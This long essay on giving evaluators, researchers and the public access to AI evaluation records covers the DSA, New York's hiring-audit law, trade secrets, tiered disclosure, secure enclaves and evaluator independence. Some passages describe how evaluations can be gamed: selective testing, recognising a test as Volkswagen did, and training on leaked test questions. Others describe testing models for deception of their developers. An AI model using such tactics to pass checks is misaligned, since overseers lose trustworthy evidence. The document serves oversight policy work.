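The EU already has a procedure for giving researchers data that companies would rather keep. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It works as follows:

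1. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can protect the data and that their project needs it.
2. If they qualify, the regulator sends the platform a reasoned request on their behalf.
3. The platform has 15 days to object, either because it does not have the data or because access would create a serious risk to security or trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request.
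4. The regulator decides on the objection within another 15 days.
5. The researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and must make their results public free of charge.

The company can object, but it does not make the decision. Kalkar and colleagues borrow this rule for the separate evaluators they propose, along with the duty to suggest an alternative and the use of secure "data vaults" that limit copying. Under their proposal, an arbitration authority settles disputes. A law could apply the same arrangement to academic access to evaluation records. A university might then apply for the hiring tool's scores for 50,000 applications, with names removed and the scores sorted by the country where each applicant earned their degree.

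| Arrangement | Who admits the researcher | Existing records | New tests | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour (proposal) | The company or, better, an independent body | None | Yes, on the version available to users | Yes, under disclosure rules |
| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | A national regulator | The data in the approved request | No | Required |
| Appointment as an expert under Article 92 of the AI Act | The Commission | Whatever the Commission shares | Yes, with up to employee-level access | Restricted by confidentiality duties |

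Article 40 has drawbacks as a model. The procedure for vetted researchers opened only in October 2025, after a long wait for detailed rules, and an AI vendor may replace its product before a project is approved. Most hiring software has far fewer than 45 million users, so a similar rule would need a threshold based on what a system decides rather than how many people use it. Companies may also resist. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a simpler part of the same article covers.

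### New York City's published bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" a hiring decision only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

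The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects each group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations of these. It does not have to cover age, disability or where someone studied, so even a complete summary might not show the rejected applicant how the tool treats foreign degrees.

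Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit report. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tool falls outside the law's definition because recruiters retain enough discretion. Outsiders cannot distinguish these employers from ones that broke the law, which is what the title refers to.

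*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 people who worked with the law. It concludes that lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Employers also have a reason not to publish, since a ratio of 0.7 could help anyone who wants to sue them for discrimination. Penalties start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for each further day of violation. If the city detects the violation, a full year could cost an employer over $500,000.

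New York City has rarely detected non-compliance with its law on automated hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department responsible had received two complaints about these tools in two years, and the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls on the subject. The department had reviewed the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

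Relying on complaints was always unlikely to work here, because applicants who don't know that software ranked them have no reason to look for an audit or report a missing one.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request records that a public body holds. They do not cover the vendor's own files, so they help when the public body is itself the deployer, as when a city buys a tool to screen its job applicants, or when a company has sent its evaluation to a regulator. In the second case, a request can yield only what the regulator received. Even if SB 53 did not exempt its quarterly summaries from requests, a journalist could obtain only the summaries.

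Public-access laws already protect business secrets. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the requirement that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Information now qualifies as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has promised confidentiality. EU rules on public access protect commercial interests and investigations unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

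Legislators still often add a specific exemption for evaluation records, as they did in SB 53 and in the drafts of AB 1018. Under a general exemption, the agency has to examine each request, and companies worry that an official will misjudge what is sensitive. A company that expects its rivals to read its report may write as little as the law allows, which leaves the regulator with less information too. Some records are also dangerous in themselves, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more contagious.

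These are good reasons to withhold particular passages but weaker reasons to exempt whole documents, because a blanket exemption also covers the number of test cases and the selection rates for men and women. Kalkar and colleagues suggest three levels of access. The company and the body that oversees evaluators would get the full report and record, as would a regulator or court where corrective action is needed. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous findings across many evaluations. Everyone would get a public statement with required sections on what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits.

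### Should the public get more?

The argument for wider publication has three premises:

1. People have a claim to evidence about systems that affect them and that they cannot avoid.
2. The regulators, evaluators and customers who already have access will miss some important problems.
3. Developers can publish useful evidence without exposing dangerous details or valuable secrets.

The first premise is hard to deny for hiring, since the applicant did not choose the tool and had no practical way to opt out. But it does not follow that she needs to read the evidence herself. Few patients read the trials of their drugs, because they trust a regulator to do it.

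Much of the argument depends on the second premise, and New York provides unusually direct evidence for it. The Comptroller's auditors there found many potential cases of non-compliance that the city's department had missed. They could check the department's work partly because the law required the summaries to be posted on public websites, where auditors could also see if one was missing. The third premise is easy to accept for selection rates but much harder to accept for complete logs.

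One objection is that summaries mislead lay readers. Suppose a vendor pools data from two employers for its published audit:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 240 of 400 (60%) | 270 of 600 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 120 of 600 (20%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 0.92 |

Women fare clearly worse at both employers, yet the published ratio is a reassuring 0.92. Pooling the employers' data raises the ratio because more of the women applied to the employer that selects more people. Local Law 144 permits pooled data under certain conditions, so publishing this ratio can be legal.

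A lay reader would almost certainly miss this, but secrecy would not help her. It would be better to publish the breakdown by employer, with names removed if necessary, because most people will rely on journalists, unions and researchers to interpret the figures. Stelling and colleagues did this for safety frameworks that few members of the public will ever read. Publishing a summary that nobody can check is worse than publishing either the breakdown or nothing, because the company can advertise the summary without critics being able to examine the figures behind it.

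The more difficult objection is that requiring vendors to publish results gives them a reason to test selectively. Suppose a vendor's tool would have a ratio above 0.8 on half of all reasonable test sets. If the vendor tries three independent sets and publishes the best result, it has an 88% chance of reporting a ratio above 0.8. It could also leave age out of its tests, or stop testing as soon as the results look good.

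Local Law 144 limits selective reporting by prescribing the calculation, so an employer cannot replace the impact ratio with a more favorable metric. But employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and most of the selective reporting seems to have happened at that step. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing, justify later changes, and report what they could not assess because information was missing. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a company could not improve its result by withholding data.

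Even with a recorded plan, a vendor that runs three tests can hide two bad results behind a good one unless somebody knows about all three. The regulator should therefore receive records of every test the vendor ran on the tool, including abandoned ones, even if the public sees only the required test. Employers that use a ranking tool but believe the law does not cover it should also have to publish a short statement saying so. This would have let the student investigators distinguish employers that considered themselves exempt from those that had simply published nothing.

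## Trade secrets, security and limits on disclosure

Companies have good reasons to withhold some parts of an evaluation record. It may contain trade secrets, dangerous instructions, other people's personal data, test questions that only work while they are unseen, or material that lawyers prepared. Companies also withhold results to avoid embarrassment. Each good reason applies to only some parts of a record, so a company that is right to refuse access to its logs may have no good reason to withhold its findings.

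### What each reason covers

| Reason | Summary | Full report | Raw record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Rarely | Passages that explain how the product works | Source code, the vendor's instructions to the model, and logs that reveal them |
| Dangerous content | Only if the finding points to a specific threat or an unfixed weakness | Detailed attack scenarios and some test methods | Most transcripts on dangerous subjects |
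| Personal data | Only figures for groups so small that they identify someone | The same | CVs, names and anything else that identifies a person |
| Unseen test questions | No | The questions, but not their number or type | The questions, the expected answers, and logs that quote them |
| Legal privilege | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, but not the underlying facts |
| Embarrassment | No | No | No |

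In EU and US law, a trade secret is roughly information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a model's owner may want to keep private: the weights, architecture, training methods, training data, exact version, safeguards, and the procedure for generating answers. The list does not include evaluation results, but a report on them can reveal listed information, for example by explaining how a safeguard works.

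Personal data in a record is protected for the sake of the people it describes, not the company. A vendor can refuse to give the rejected applicant other people's CVs, but it cannot cite privacy to withhold her own score. Removing names may not make the CVs anonymous, because a former employer and a graduation year can identify someone.

Test questions need to stay hidden only until the evaluator stops using them, because a developer that has seen the questions could train its next model on them.

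Legal privilege depends more on how a record was made than on what it contains, so the same error rate could be privileged in one file and open to discovery in another. In the Workday case, according to Houston Harbaugh, the judge relied on an earlier ruling that the raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be. Workday claimed privilege over its lawyers' selection, not over the raw applicant data. Favro, in *AI Governance*, finds the outcome striking because the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the facts they discuss. He contrasts it with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which a court treated a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs as an ordinary business document even though lawyers were apparently involved.

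Embarrassment does not justify withholding anything, and companies seldom give it as their reason. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Asking whether the company would publish the figure if it were favourable helps to identify this motive. A vendor that advertises equal error rates for men and women, but calls the rates for older applicants a trade secret, is probably protecting its reputation.

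### A biological test with a harmless conclusion

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures with viruses. With its safeguards switched off, the model answers 31% correctly, compared with 45% for trained virologists, so the evaluator concludes that the model is less useful than an expert for this work. The evaluator can safely publish that conclusion, but publishing the transcripts would disclose 93 correct answers to questions about growing viruses.

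*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposes three tiers of disclosure for these evaluations. The public would get the research question, the general method, the main findings, the limits of the study, and an example question with any dangerous details removed. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers, would also get the full threat scenario and detailed methods and interpretation of the results. Specific weaknesses of a model would go only to those who need to act on them, which may include a deployer. Private test sets would go only to developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision.

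McCaslin and colleagues drew up their reporting standard, STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They want the public report to include the number of questions, the grading method, the exact version of the model, which safeguards were active, the uncertainty of the score and how people performed on the same test. These details would not help anyone grow a virus, but readers would learn that the 31% has a margin of error of about five points and that the evaluator had not simply measured how often the safeguards refused to answer.

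The two proposals differ on how much to disclose about elicitation, the work an evaluator does to get the best performance out of a model. STREAM calls for a sufficiently detailed public description. The Frontier Model Forum would generally keep the details within trusted networks because they could help people misuse the model, but it acknowledges that many experts would publish them. The 31% is weak evidence that the model is safe if the evaluator spent an afternoon on simple prompting, but much stronger evidence if they spent six weeks on extra training and tool-building. The forum suggests publishing the hours spent and the general approach, which would let readers tell these cases apart without revealing the details that could enable misuse.

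McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving details that have to stay out of the public report to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. Readers would then have to trust the third party, so it should state how many transcripts it read, whether it graded them again and where it disagreed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues for more detailed public reporting so that a wider range of experts can suggest improvements, because the science is young and developers sometimes test under severe time pressure. Where publication is too dangerous, several vetted reviewers could partly substitute for that wider group, since a single reviewer can miss things.

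How much a company can safely publish may also depend on the result. The forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because a mistaken reassurance could lead to an unsafe release, while details of how a model failed at a dangerous task give little help to an attacker. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the forum would allow researchers to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Publishing nothing in such cases would be a mistake, because readers would soon learn to treat a missing report as a sign of a dangerous model.

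The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that information about a weakness could circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The forum's members would have to follow whatever norms emerge, so they have an interest in keeping the public tier small. The forum's *Publications* list dates the proposal to March 2025 and shows no revised version among the issue briefs.

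### Error rates as a trade secret

In the second case, the hiring tool's vendor has measured how often the tool wrongly ranks qualified applicants too low to reach a recruiter. It tested 1,000 qualified people with domestic degrees and 200 with foreign degrees:

| Group | Qualified applicants tested | Wrongly ranked too low | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic degrees | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
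| Foreign degrees | 200 | 48 | 24% |

The employer asks for this table, and the vendor replies that it is a trade secret.

The table is certainly secret, and it has some commercial value, since employers might stop buying the tool if they saw it. Disclosure could cost the vendor money by helping a rival build a better product or by showing customers that this product is worse than they thought. Trade secret law exists mainly to prevent the first kind of loss. But the legal definition does not clearly separate the two, and US courts have sometimes protected knowledge of what does not work, so the vendor's argument has some basis.

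Trade secrecy is still a poor argument for withholding the error rates. A rival's engineers would not learn from the table how the tool reads a CV, what weight it gives to a degree or how to avoid the same fault. The employer would learn that the tool misses qualified people with foreign degrees twice as often as other qualified people. The employer also needs the counts, which are no more secret than the rates. With them, it can calculate that the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap between the two groups runs from about 6 to 18 points, so chance is a poor explanation.

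The vendor has a stronger case for withholding the raw record. A rival with all 1,200 CVs and their scores could start to work out how the tool weighs different qualifications, and could use the test set without paying to assemble one. The CVs also contain real people's personal information. The vendor could therefore withhold the individual cases but disclose the error rates, the counts and a description of how it chose the CVs.

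The vendor might reasonably worry that a rival will test its own tool on easier CVs and advertise a lower error rate, which is a reason to publish the test conditions alongside the rates. New York City already requires employers covered by its hiring law to publish similar figures, namely selection rates by sex and ethnicity.

If the trade secret argument fails, the vendor may claim privilege, as Workday did, although a legal duty to run the test would weaken that claim. Houston Harbaugh also warns that a company citing favourable results in its defence risks having to hand over the data behind them.

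### Who would get what under a tiered scheme

Most disputes will involve several of these reasons at once. Kalkar and colleagues propose a scheme for records made by independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies with an official designation to check AI systems against set criteria. It divides the findings into five tiers:

| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
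| Full findings | The evaluated company and the body that designates and oversees IVOs; a regulator or court where corrective action is needed | The whole report and record, including confidential material |
| Case-specific findings | Those who settle a dispute about the evaluation | The parts that bear on the dispute |
| Deployment- and use-relevant findings | The developer and the deployer, where the evaluation used information from both; also insurers and buyers | What concerns each party's own system and responsibilities, without the other's secrets |
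| Aggregate insights | Certification, validation and standards bodies, policymakers and the public | Anonymous patterns across many evaluations, such as recurring failures |
| Public statement | Everyone | What the IVO examined, the overall result and its limits |

An IVO would write down what information it needs, and the oversight body would check that the request is proportionate to the question and the risk. A company that objects would have to propose an alternative, as platforms must under the Digital Services Act. If the IVO and the company still disagree, the arbitration authority would choose between the request and the alternative, and its decision would be final and binding.

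For example, an IVO might ask for the logs of 2,000 scored CVs, and the vendor might offer the same logs with its instructions to the model blacked out. The authority should accept the offer if the IVO only wants to compare scores between groups, but the blacked-out logs would be useless for finding out whether the vendor instructed the model to prefer domestic degrees.

A panel of other IVOs, paid from a pooled fund, would hear disputes about the findings. The company could contest a finding, or correct the fault and have the IVO test the system again. Any remaining disagreement would stay visible in the record.

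An IVO that mishandled confidential material could lose its designation and face legal penalties. This gives companies some protection, but Kalkar and colleagues concede that nobody has established how much protection confidential information needs during an evaluation. Companies will refuse access if the protection is too weak, but they can use overly strict protection to suppress findings.

### Why "insufficient evidence" has to be a possible result

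Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. Kalkar and colleagues report that when the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide it in a credible, complete and timely form, which delayed later audits.

An evaluator that lacks evidence should be able to report "insufficient evidence", as Kalkar and colleagues propose, rather than having to pass or fail the system. If it had to pass any system in which it found no fault, a vendor could improve its result by withholding logs that reveal one. But failing every system with missing evidence would mean failing an employer that never recorded its applicants' ethnicity, even if its tool treated everyone equally.

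A vendor that expects to fail would still rather have "insufficient evidence" on its report. So this result should have consequences that depend on why the evidence is missing. If nobody collected it, the remedy is to start collecting it. If the vendor refused to release it after losing the arbitration, a regulator could treat the refusal much as courts treat a defendant that hides evidence, or suspend the tool's use in hiring until the vendor complies. The public statement should also give the reason, so that customers can tell which vendors lacked the evidence and which withheld it.

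### Does the scheme give deployers enough?

For the delivery company, the scheme has an advantage over a right to documents. An IVO could compare the employer's rankings with the model developer's records of its March update and tell the employer that the update had lowered the ranking of foreign degrees, without revealing how the developer had trained the model. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share information with IVOs that evaluate deployed systems. They cite Article 53 of the AI Act as a comparable rule, but that article does not entitle companies that build on a model to its evaluation results, so legislators would need to word the new duty more strongly.

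The employer's position is weaker if the vendor had the tool evaluated before selling it. The third tier covers evaluations that draw on information from both the developer and the deployer, and the vendor's evaluation used nothing from the employer. Kalkar and colleagues extend the same standard to procurement evaluations, and list deployers among those who should get relevant findings about systems they integrate. But they do not clearly say that every later customer can claim the findings of an evaluation the vendor had already completed. Without such a claim, the employer would have only the public statement.

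Even an employer that qualifies might receive too little. "Relevant findings" could mean a sentence stating that the tool performs adequately for office jobs, or a table of error rates with counts and test conditions. Kalkar and colleagues do not specify who would decide how much to disclose. The arbitration authority would hear disputes between an IVO and a company, so an employer that wanted more from its vendor would apparently have nowhere to take its complaint.

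With three changes, the scheme would give deployers enough information. Anyone who uses an evaluated product should be entitled to the relevant findings, whether or not they contributed data. Those findings should include at least the version tested, the test conditions, the number of cases and the results for each group. A deployer should also be able to take a dispute about missing findings to the arbitration authority. None of these changes would require the vendor to give its customers source code or raw logs.

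### Rooms, queries and enclaves

Sometimes an outsider needs to examine raw material that the company cannot safely release. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) describes a role for government in determining what access evaluators need and which safeguards should accompany it. There are three main ways to let an outsider inspect the material without giving them a copy.

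A secure room is the simplest way to show someone a record while limiting disclosure. The visitor leaves their phone outside, reads the record on a computer without an internet connection, and takes away only notes that the host has checked. This suits records that someone has to read closely, like the logs in which researchers found the faults in τ-Bench Airline. It cannot stop visitors from remembering what they read, and a company that runs the room can see what they read and may control which files are there.

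In a remote query system, the evaluator sends a program to the data and gets back only the result. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. OpenMined, also a non-profit, develops PySyft, the software they used. It works like this:

1. The evaluator receives mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents.
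2. They write a program and test it on the mock data.
3. The developer reviews the program and approves it or asks for changes.
4. The program runs on the real data, on the developer's own computers.
5. The developer inspects the result before releasing it.

EleutherAI hosted a private training set of more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied some that contained a lot of material about three fairly benign biological agents. The evaluator used these agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones and searched for them with a keyword method that gives more weight to rare words. The search flagged about 60 documents.

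| Search term | Precision (share of flagged documents that were relevant) | Recall (share of relevant documents found) |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

The trial showed that an outsider could learn whether the material was present without reading the data, which was its main aim. But the search was fairly crude. It missed over 40% of the relevant influenza documents, and nearly nine in ten of the documents it flagged for RSV were irrelevant. OpenMined could calculate these figures because it already knew which documents were relevant. A real evaluator would not know this, so if a search found nothing, they could not tell whether the dataset was clean or the search was poor. OpenMined therefore advises evaluators to measure how well their method works before they run it remotely.

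The evaluator received only a summary of the results, after EleutherAI had inspected them. This would be a serious weakness with a less cooperative developer, which could reject programs that might reveal problems or withhold unfavorable results. An outside body could review the programs and results instead, or at least record every refusal.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner while a program runs. The vendor can load its model and the evaluator its test, and only the agreed result comes out. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which program ran. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an early demonstration that could only run benchmarks and had to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator.

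### Evaluators have secrets too

Most of these methods protect the developer from the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the evaluator needs protection as well. They write $P_M$ for what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ for what it needs to know from the evaluator, with $P_E$ and $R_E$ for the evaluator's equivalents. There is a "mutual privacy problem" when both sides need something that the other wants to hide:

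$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

An evaluator may need training data that the developer wants to keep private. The developer may want to monitor the evaluator's activity to make sure it stays within agreed limits, but this would reveal the unseen test questions.

Evaluators usually send their questions through an interface that the developer runs, so the developer can record them. Some developers let certain customers choose to have no data kept, but the researchers do not know whether evaluators get this option or could verify that no data is kept. The creators of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, would therefore test OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set, not their fully private one.

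Evaluation methods may also need to be kept confidential. A developer who knows that the evaluator will measure only how many qualified applicants a tool accepts can raise that number by making the tool accept almost everyone. Volkswagen used its detailed knowledge of the official emissions test to program its cars to recognise the test and run cleanly only during it.

Keeping an evaluator's methods secret has drawbacks. After an early audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can provide much of this help without seeing the test, by giving evaluators more information about the model. Secrecy also makes it harder to notice a bad evaluator. They propose an accreditation body to check evaluators, and more openness where the subject is less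 sensitive. For example, an evaluator of hiring tools could publish its full method and keep only the current test CVs private.

The tiered scheme that Kalkar and colleagues propose has a flaw. It would give the evaluated company the full record, presumably including the test questions, and the company could then train its next system on them. The evaluator should be able to withhold from the company any questions it plans to reuse, while showing them to the oversight body. So that the company can contest a finding, the evaluator could release the questions behind that finding and stop using them.

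### What these methods cannot yet do

None of these methods proves that a developer has supplied the right record. An enclave can show which program ran on which file, but not that the file contains all of last year's logs. OpenMined lists as future work a way to prove that a query ran on the promised data. Developers could partly solve this problem by depositing a digital fingerprint of each record with an outside body as soon as a test ends. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An evaluator could then detect later changes, but not whether the developer had removed logs before making the deposit.

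Evaluators also have no technical way to ensure that a developer is not recording their questions. Researchers have proposed audits based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing the data behind it. But the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect the model and assume that its owner can see the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving that an interface keeps no log. The European Commission can legally require a developer to switch off its logging, but this works only if the developer complies.

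Matching the tested version to the one in use should be easier. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. The delivery company could then check whether the number on the evaluation matches the one on the tool it uses. For now, the company would have to trust the developer to change the number with every change to the model, because a cryptographic guarantee of the match is a longer-term prospect.

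## What makes an evaluator separate and what it gets to see

If the delivery company had written its own screening tool, it would be both developer and deployer. A law that gives deployers a right to developers' evaluation records would then entitle the company only to its own files. It would give the rejected applicant and everyone else outside the company no right to see them.

When a company builds an AI system only for its own use, no customer exists who could ask for the test results. This was true of Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, and it is true of the agents that AI developers use internally to write code, run experiments and test new models. Regulators and courts can obtain some of these records where their powers allow. Otherwise, an evaluator may be the only person outside the company who sees them.

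An evaluator can also help when no record exists. Kalkar and colleagues report that organisations often collect no information about what happens when people use an AI tool, even when the company that built the tool also deploys it. An evaluator who can run tests and question staff might still find out what happens.

### Five kinds of separation

An auditing firm has little room to disagree with the vendor in the hiring example if the vendor picks the firm, pays it, decides what it may examine and approves the report. The vendor could still call the firm independent because it owns no part of the firm.

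Personal ties between evaluators and developers are harder to see than ownership. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between current evaluators and the staff of leading developers, who move in the same professional circles and often hold similar views about which risks matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a cooling-off period for people who move from developers to auditors or the reverse. This makes an auditor less likely to go easy on a company in the hope of a job there, but it doesn't address the views that auditors and developers share.

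A vendor that can choose its auditor has an incentive to pick one whose previous clients passed. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. If every auditor demanded the same access and the same freedom to publish, companies could not pick one for demanding less. Lenient auditors would still attract clients, though, unless a public authority assigned auditors or could remove bad ones from an approved list.

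An evaluation firm that hopes to be hired again also has a reason to soften its report. Companies and governments could fund audits in other ways, but an evaluator that takes no fee from the company may still worry about being refused access in the future.

A vendor that controls an audit's scope can mislead readers even if the report contains no false statements. If the vendor asks for tests of sex and race only, the report won't cover foreign degrees, and a customer may assume that the auditor checked them and found no problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for auditors to define their own metrics and criteria, and Kalkar and colleagues want reports to distinguish planned tests from those added during the evaluation.

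Control of publication matters most to outside parties. An honest, thorough report is of no use to the applicant if the vendor withholds it. The vendor can still use the report to fix the tool, so it may have good reasons to hire a demanding evaluator and then keep the results to itself.

### How laws test for independence

American legislators have written several tests of who counts as an independent evaluator, and most of them concern the evaluator's ties to the company.

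| Law or bill | What it asks of the evaluator | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | To be designated by the state, it must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | Whether to have an evaluation at all |
| California's AB 1405 (enacted September 2026) | Registration with the state by 2029 | Which registered auditor to use, if any |
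| Illinois's SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | Competence, and financial independence from the large developers | Which auditor to retain |
| Ohio's HB 628 (introduced December 2025) | Independence from the AI industry and rigorous methods; the state can revoke the licence | Whether to have an evaluation at all |
| AI Civil Rights Act (proposed in Congress) | No part in making or deploying the algorithm, and no financial interest in the company beyond routine payment for the audit | Which auditor to hire and pay |

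How separate an evaluator must be under SB 813 depends largely on how California's Government Operations Agency, which will grant the designations, interprets "independence". The agency could look only at whether a developer owns shares in the evaluator, or it could ask who sets the scope of an evaluation and who can stop publication. Kalkar and colleagues describe AB 1405 as a registration requirement and list no independence test for it. Registration helps customers find out who audits AI professionally, but it doesn't make those auditors independent.

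The Illinois requirement that an auditor be "financially independent" is probably less strict than it sounds. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the law requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". The developer therefore chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, so the requirement can hardly rule out the audit fee itself. It may rule out shareholdings and other business. A sensible regulator would also consider how much the auditor depends on the fee. A $2 million audit is 0.5% of the income of a firm that earns $400 million a year, but half the income of a firm that earns $4 million.

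The AI Civil Rights Act is more open about this, since it expressly permits routine payment. The bill sets up no other source of money, so without that exception hardly anyone could carry out the audits it requires. But routine payment also gives an auditor a reason to please its client.

Two other measures affect the stakes when an evaluator is too close to the company. Connecticut's HB 5222 lets the state approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot, and companies that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If the hiring tool had passed, the vendor might cite the result against the rejected applicant, who had no say in the choice of evaluator. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would stop a developer from threatening to sue over an unwelcome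 report, but it would also protect an evaluator that was merely careless.

### Why outsiders see less

A developer's own testers have the most access and the least independence. As evaluators become more separate, the developer has more reason to restrict what they see, because it cannot dismiss them or edit their reports.

Not all of these reasons are self-serving. The January 2026 taxonomy of access by Charnock and colleagues notes that someone who sees a model's log-probabilities, the numbers behind its choice of each word, can work out details of its size and architecture. An evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Staff also have to spend time supervising visitors, which they may have no experience of doing. The researchers think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that shut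 off automatically and rules that limit each visitor to what their task requires.

Time is often the scarcest kind of access. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can debug and rerun their tests, which helps them find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss. More time can also help the developer, because a rushed evaluator may overestimate a danger.

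The taxonomy treats access to the model, information about it and time as separate matters, then combines the first two into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send questions and read answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal signals | Substantial | A release with a large jump in ability |
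| AL3 | White-box: all the internals, including further training | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not say what that involves. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. This is their own reading, and they expect the standards to change. If the AI Office adopted this reading, a developer could no longer claim that a few days of questions and answers were appropriate for its most capable new model.

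Three levels make access easier to discuss, but real arrangements don't always fit them. An evaluator could have deep access to the model and almost no documents, or the reverse. It is therefore better for a report to list what the evaluator received than to give only the level.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has a separate four-level scale for how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the highest, they could rule out any deception that would change their conclusions. The paper describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice and recommends it for leading developers in general. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and considers the two highest levels infeasible for now. Readers of any current audit must therefore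 trust the company to some extent, however independent the auditor is.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. The standard's conditions for embedded assessments, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues adopt as a minimum, also cover independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and manage conflicts of interest. They should have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and their pay should not depend on the result.

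These conditions cover payment and publication better than the American laws do, but they are voluntary and leave much to judgement. An ordinary account may be "enough" access to test a chatbot for bias, but testing whether a company's monitoring works might require its source code. According to the taxonomy, AEF-1 does not specify when each method of access is necessary. An evaluator with little bargaining power could accept too little access and still report that it had met the standard.

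AEF-1 is probably more useful as a template for disclosure. An evaluator can use it to record what the company provided and what it refused, so readers can judge whether the access was enough.

### Embedded assessments

An evaluator has to see a company at work to learn how its staff respond when a monitoring system flags one of its agents, because none of the access levels would show this. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices.

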